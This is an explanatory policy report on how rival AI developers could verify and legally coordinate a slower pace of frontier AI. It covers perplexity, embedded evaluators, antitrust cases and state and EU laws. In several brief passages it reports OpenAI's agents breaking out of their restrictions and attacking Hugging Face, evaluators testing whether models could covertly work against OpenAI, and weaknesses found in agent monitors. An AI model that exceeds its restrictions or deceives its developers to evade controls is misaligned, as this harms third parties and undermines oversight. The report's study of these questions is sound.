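Outsiders can check how much compute a developer uses more easily than anything else it might report, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. If 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations in total.

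Compute is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Since METR does not think faster growth in compute caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a rule that held compute to its old growth rate would have missed it. A fixed cap would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, after two years the cap would allow models that would once have needed nine times as much compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would need to know how quickly the methods were improving, which developers try to keep secret.

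### Test scores

Tests measure what a model can do, however its developer achieved it, but they are not yet precise enough to enforce a limit on how fast models improve. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate has Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If a rule allowed 1.5 times the old pace, METR could not have said for certain whether Anthropic had broken it, even after 11 weeks with the company's data. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

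The result depends on which models the testers see. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a limit based on those tests could not have distinguished GPT-4 from a more capable model.

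### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that he expects to last longer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pre-training teaches a model to predict the next one. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not trained on. Testers record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then calculate the exponential of the average negative log-probability over all N tokens:

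perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

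OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives log-perplexities, which are the averages before the last step in calculating perplexity. The other numbers below follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
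| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly appear as this score falls, regardless of how much of the research AI did. If he is right, developers could set a perplexity limit without having to decide when AI-assisted research becomes full recursive self-improvement. He wants them to agree not to go below a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

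Pachocki also lists four weaknesses of the measure. The first is that scores are hard to compare across companies, because developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI's published scores measure how well models predict its own internal code, which other companies do not normally have.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their models' perplexities aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a 24-byte passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of 1/4,096. One divides it into six tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. The other divides it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/8, and has a perplexity of 8. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests using bits per byte, which divides by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models would then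 score 0.5.

Companies can compare their models directly if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman's announcement of the result and notes that the two companies also divide text in the same way. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if at first outsiders can only compare each company's models with its earlier ones. Anthropic may have to wait until at least mid-December because of legal restrictions on what a company can publish after listing its shares.

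The second, more serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure progress outside pre-training, including the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning models arrived in between. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

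Perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts. Finally, no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach this minimum, so evenly spaced limits would not be equally cautious.

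Perplexity could still give useful warning of a sudden advance in pre-training, which Pachocki thinks AI research could produce as early as 2027. But it can't be the only measure, and OpenAI does not propose that it should be.

### Evaluators inside the company

All of these measures require someone to check what the developer reports. Banking offers a precedent, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because the banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He wants them to report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check that the developer keeps its safety commitments.

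On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

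Anthropic admits that the comparison with banks is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR's team is also very small, at six people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and expects METR's six to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

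After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A narrow task is more manageable. METR's *Updates* records that in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of testing the software OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses.

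### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, all with narrower assignments than the employee-like access that Altman had promised.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it can talk to |
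| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*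 (2026) reports.

The most important gap for a shared speed limit is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI adopted a 60-day waiting period, none of the evaluators would be responsible for confirming that it waited. The assessments are still useful for finding dangerous behaviour, and Mowshowitz welcomes them as a first step because OpenAI chose credible partners and let them in voluntarily.

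### Who pays, and who may publish?

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The access probably matters more than the free use, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and either could respond to a harsh report by not inviting METR back.

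METR's record so far suggests that it is willing to take that risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the dangers of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic widened METR's access between the two reviews, so the first evidently did not end the relationship.

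The other evaluators vary in how independent they are. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But one of its partners, Accenture's AI firm Faculty, is a business. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

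In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it does not ask to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's talks had progressed within days, and METR got the right to publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's permission to publish.

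Trade secrets make a speed limit particularly hard to verify, because evidence of how fast a developer is moving is also what its rivals want to see. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's November study. That study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat, but the programme would face the same conflict. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

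A waiting period would require much less disclosure. An evaluator could publicly report that a developer finished a model on 1 March and first used it for capability research on 2 May, without revealing how the model works. It would be harder to judge whether two developers interpret "significantly greater capabilities" in the same way, because the same person would ideally inspect both companies. The companies fear that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival, and one measure under discussion would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect the secrets, but nobody could then compare the two companies directly.

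### Checks between countries

Embedded evaluators would be much harder to place in a foreign company. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an American nonprofit employee-like access, and Washington would probably object to Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) notes that countries' ability to agree on limits may depend on whether each can tell that the others are complying.

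Governments could start by counting chips. Manufacturers already have records of how many advanced chips they have sold, and a shared register could list who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the number of chips with the register. If they expected 100,000 and found 90,000, they could ask about the missing 10,000. A small error in the count might be tolerable, because 10,000 chips would need 1,000 days to do the computation that 100,000 chips do in 100 days. Neither an international register nor a right to inspect exists yet, but creating them would take an agreement more than new technology.

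The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so verifying a limit on training requires more evidence than a count of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

| Layer | What it could tell another country | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Which work a chip has done, in a record the chip signs | Needs years of development and testing |
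| Devices that monitor the network | Whether traffic between chips fits the work the operator declared | Needs development and testing |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signals | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work, without relying on their software | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about undeclared work | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree with the records | Could start once countries agree |
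| Intelligence agencies | Large data centres and signs of undeclared activity | Exists now |

The first three layers could eventually give countries detailed evidence without showing them each other's models, but Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. They also call for protections against abuse, since a system that can monitor the world's AI chips would give whoever controlled it a lot of power.

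The layers that rely on people are available much sooner, but they are less precise. A satellite can show that a country has built an enormous data centre, but not whether the model inside has passed a capability threshold. A whistleblower might know this, but rivals cannot count on one coming forward. Under an agreement made in the next year or two, rivals could therefore verify limits on the number of chips or the construction of data centres with more confidence than limits on perplexity or a waiting period. But limits on chips and data centres would restrain capability less directly, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

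### What happens when a check finds a breach?

Several imperfect checks can be effective together. If each of six checks has a 30% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one catches it is 88% if they fail independently, but only 30% if they all fail for the same reason. A higher chance of detection also means a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose four compliant developers each train six models a year, and each model is checked once, with a 5% chance of a false accusation. The chance of at least one false accusation in the first year is then 71%. If any accusation freed the other developers from the limit, the agreement would probably collapse over a mistake.

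Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how to handle an accusation. The accused company might get two weeks to explain, after which an evaluator would examine the disputed records and publish a finding. Only a confirmed breach would lead to a penalty or release the others from the limit. OpenAI's proposal includes no such procedure, as Constantin noted. Anthropic's arrangement lets METR report if the company used a new model for capability research too early, but it sets no penalty, and METR could not make the company stop.

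## Does competition law allow rivals to slow down together?

A shared limit on the pace of AI development would need checks and penalties to work, but these would also make it look more like a cartel. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or restrict what they sell, and it also has to catch and punish members who cheat. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements to hold back quality or innovation as well as agreements on price.

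A developer that slows down alone runs no risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Two developers can also slow down at the same time if each decides independently. They risk violating Section 1 if each slows down because the other has promised to, and most proposals for a shared limit require such promises.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as unlawful in themselves. A plaintiff then has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court will not consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

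1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also has benefits for competition, such as making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that the defendants could have achieved those benefits with less harm to competition.

### What could developers agree on?

**Sharing a vulnerability.** Suppose developer A finds a way of wording requests that gets past its model's safeguards, and warns developers B and C that their models probably have the same weakness. This kind of cooperation carries the least antitrust risk. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Developer A should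 leave out the release date of its next model, which B and C do not need in order to fix the flaw.

If all three developers adopt a common test of new models' hacking ability, customers can compare the results, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The main danger is that established companies write the test to keep others out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. AI developers could similarly write a test that no open-weight model could pass.

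Rival AI companies should also be careful about exchanging private test scores. Two federal appeals courts recently considered whether hotels had colluded through shared pricing software. In both cases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), liability depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. An evaluator who carried unpublished results from one AI company to another might create a similar problem. Publishing the results would be safer, although developers could also learn from them how far behind they are.

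If two AI developers promise each other not to release their next models before 1 March, customers cannot switch to one when the other is slow. A court could treat this much like an agreement to cut supply. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, partly by introducing them only on jointly chosen dates. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

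A delay would be easier to defend if it were a small part of a legitimate joint project. For example, companies A and B might each withhold a hacking model for 30 days while a browser maker repaired a flaw the models had found.

**Agreeing a cap on capability** is the riskiest of the four because it stops companies from competing to make the product better, perhaps indefinitely. OpenAI's limit relative to people would have this problem if developers adopted it by agreement. A 60-day waiting period would leave them free to build the best model they could, but they would still be agreeing to build it more slowly. Mondaq's analysis treats discussions of capabilities, release timing and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than sharing information about threats. Courts are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement without looking at its effects, so developers might get to justify theirs,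 but the Supreme Court has already rejected the justification they would most like to give.

### Can danger justify an agreement?

The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers once barred members from discussing prices with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the ban without deciding whether the society was right. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so defendants could not argue that competition itself was unreasonable. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since cars, drugs and countless other products can hurt people.

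AI developers would argue, much as the engineers did, that competition makes them hurry, that hurrying makes AI dangerous, and that they should therefore be allowed to compete less. A court could believe the first two claims and still reject the third. The developers could not distinguish their case by replying that a rogue AI agent can harm people who never bought anything from its maker, because a collapsing bridge can do the same.

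The decision does not forbid every safety standard. The Court accepted that an ethical code may promote competition, and a common test that helps customers choose a safe model might do the same. Developers could also argue that businesses will not buy AI agents they don't trust, so common safeguards would enlarge the market. That argument is plausible for safeguards but weak for a cap, because a cap keeps better products off the market even if customers would trust them.

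The Court held to this position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case on payments to college athletes, where it again rejected the argument that a restraint should be excused because it serves important social aims. One expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The expert also worries that if safety could justify an agreement among rivals, companies would soon propose other social aims as justifications.

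### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. They hope to represent paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1 and seeks an injunction and triple damages. The plaintiffs' central argument, which resembles the one in the engineers' case, is that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

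The plaintiffs say that the companies made their deal in public, mostly in one day, whereas most plaintiffs in cartel cases have to uncover a secret one.

| Who | What he said, according to the complaint | What he promised in saying it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Developers should coordinate to limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk (SpaceXAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
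| Altman (OpenAI) | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The essay describes the right path forward | Nothing specific |

These statements show that the four men shared an opinion, but Section 1 requires the plaintiffs to show that the companies committed to a common course. The only specific promise that two of them made was to admit embedded evaluators, and a company can do that without slowing down. Nobody named a rate of progress, a date or a level of capability.

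The plaintiffs' claims about private contact could matter more. They allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been working together for several weeks. Any discussion of security flaws was probably lawful, but the plaintiffs would have a much better case if the group discussed when to release models. The plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July, but its signatories were asking for government support, and the law generally protects such requests even when competitors make them together.

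Amodei's openness about the law may hurt the defence. He wrote that the government would need to issue a waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning its own safety work. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks are now in the complaint. A jury might conclude that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, although Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which OpenAI can do alone.

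The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that they lost anything. They say that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, and so overpay if the improvements slow while the price stays the same. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them for a year. They would lose $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. But the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products on sale, and several of the companies have released stronger models since.

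In another case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The AI subscribers could face the same difficulty, since they would have to show which better model they would have received, and when. OpenAI could also argue that it paused training because its own agents had broken out of their restrictions, not because Anthropic had asked it to.

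The lawsuit is at an early stage. In late October the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and take its part to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The court has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December and has not certified the subscribers as a class.

Companies could still slow AI development if the plaintiffs won. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies determine how safe it is.

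### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei asked the government to mediate between developers or to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would let developers discuss a common pace, but it might not let them agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

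FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is anything that keeps new competitors out. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can afford compliance departments that a start-up cannot, and an exemption could let them write the rules together. Several of the Chamber's experts are just as wary, and one points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

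The charge fits some proposals better than others. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so a small company would not have to wait. A common cap would help weaker developers catch up with the leaders. But it would also stop the rival the leaders have most reason to fear, a newcomer with a much better model, from overtaking them.

The Justice Department has been more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety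 work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Kanter is probably right about sharing vulnerabilities and running common tests. But he also says that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe. That is wrong if developers are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Even then, it doesn't follow that the companies should be free to agree on a slowdown themselves, since a government could make all of them slow down without exempting any of them from competition law.

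### Which routes are open?

| Route | What it could cover | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| A policy statement like the one from 2014 | Sharing flaws, incidents and defences | Tells companies how federal agencies intend to enforce the law, but private plaintiffs can still sue |
| A business review letter | One project that the companies describe in advance | Tells them whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge it, but private plaintiffs can still sue |
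| A statute | Anything Congress chooses, including a common pace | Can block both government and private lawsuits |
| A government rule | A waiting period or threshold for each developer | Developers obey the rule and need no agreement with each other |

A new policy statement is the easiest of these to produce and would suit sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports, but it would not settle whether developers may agree on a pace. The subscribers' lawsuit shows that companies also have to worry about being sued by their own customers, even over safety work that the agencies approve of. Guidance may still influence a judge, according to Mondaq's analysis.

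A business review letter would work better for a specific project, such as a joint testing laboratory. The companies would describe who could join, what they would share and how they would keep their release plans separate, and the department would say whether it intended to challenge the project. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. These replies often take months, but in 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests related to the pandemic within seven days. The Chamber's experts most often said that companies need guidance like this rather than a formal exemption, though the Chamber published only a handful of responses.

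Congress can exempt narrow kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. In 2015 it allowed companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats, initially for ten years. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the risk for joint research projects and standards bodies that notify the government, since a successful plaintiff usually recovers only the actual loss. In the example of the 10 million subscribers, that would be $120 million instead of $360 million. An exemption for a shared speed limit would have to go much further than either law. One of the Chamber's experts fears that advances in technology would soon make it obsolete.

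A government rule is the best way to limit pace. If the law made every frontier developer wait 60 days, Anthropic would not need a promise from OpenAI, and neither company would have to discuss its plans with the other. The companies could also lobby for the rule. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI "separately" repeated their calls for tighter rules, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Making these calls separately was legally safer than agreeing on limits between themselves.

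Informal government approval does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known of and approved their efforts to prop up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The same would presumably apply to anything companies agreed at the regular meetings under the White House Accord.

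Hanley and Rao (2026, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In the meantime, developers could share information about flaws and support common tests, while keeping their release plans private and each deciding alone how long to wait.

### What about European law?

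Developers that sell in the European Union must also obey its competition law, wherever they are based. *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how that law might apply to cooperation on AI safety, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI. The main rule, Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, forbids agreements that restrict competition and explicitly mentions those that limit "technical development". It therefore describes a cap on capability more directly than the Sherman Act does.

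In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three companies had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be holding back a danger instead of a health benefit, but the decision shows that an agreement between rivals to limit innovation can break EU competition law even if they never discuss prices.

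EU law also makes it easier to prove that companies worked together. The Commission can do so without a formal agreement by showing a "concerted practice", in which companies knowingly coordinate instead of competing, or an exchange of information. Mayer Brown reports that a senior Commission official made this point about pricing software. Public statements may be enough to raise concern. In 2016, 14 container shipping companies changed how they announced future prices because the Commission worried that the announcements helped them coordinate.

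European law gives developers a better chance to justify an agreement. Article 101 permits an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements also count some benefits to society, if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers the agreement harms. A safer pace might pass that test, since AI subscribers would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else. But the guidelines were not written for AI safety, and developers would have to show that no restriction milder than a common pace would achieve the same benefit.

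The companies could ask the European Commission for informal guidance before they agreed to anything. They would need to do so even if Congress gave them an exemption, because it would not bind the Commission. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

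## Can governments make the limits binding at home and abroad?

If a law slowed every frontier developer, they would not need to make agreements with each other. By early December 2026, no government had passed such a law. The US government relied on a voluntary accord with six companies, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws that mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks.

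### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the title does not mean AI far beyond human ability. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

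1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The 308-word Accord provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, and it leaves the companies to work out the standards among themselves. It also sets no limit on pace. If an auditor found a serious fault in a model's safeguards, the company could continue training without breaking the law.

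Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it. Arnold & Porter warns that regulators could still treat breaking a public promise as a deceptive practice, and that securities regulators could act if a listed company misled its investors. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, could therefore face legal action for claiming that an auditor had approved controls the auditor had never seen, but not for admitting that it was going too fast.

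According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the administration met the signatories on 3 December and announced some dates. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the end of January. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have set up these bodies, but not whether they work well.

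### What can the existing laws delay?

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Both laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

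Large developers in New York will also have to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may not develop or operate a frontier model there until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of a new oversight office's costs. These requirements could delay a training run, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, and no official has to approve the model.

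Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first. The auditor will check whether the developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But an annual audit could discover that a developer broke its own rules many months after it happened, and by then the model might have helped build its successors.

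| Rule | Starts | Can it delay a training run? | An internal deployment? | A release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No | No | No |
| California | January 2026 | No | Only if the developer's own framework does | Until the developer publishes its report |
| New York | January 2027 | Until the developer files its statement and pays | Same, or if its own framework does | Until the developer publishes its report |
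| Illinois | January 2027, audits from 2028 | No | Only if the developer's own framework does | Until the developer publishes its report |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No | Mostly no | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The state laws can make a developer's own promises more binding. Suppose a company put a 14-day waiting period into its framework and then used a new model for capability research on day five. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the attorney general could sue the company for failing to follow its framework. The company could avoid a suit by dropping the waiting period first, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

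The fines are also small. New York can demand up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. The original penalties were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original law also banned large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended text omits that ban, which could have stopped a release.

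Even the duty to report incidents within 72 hours has large gaps. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. A similar attack in New York in 2027 would probably count as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state might therefore never hear about a warning sign because the damage was too small.

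The European Union has stronger powers over releases. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue. But these rules would largely not apply to a developer that used a model only for its own research outside the EU.

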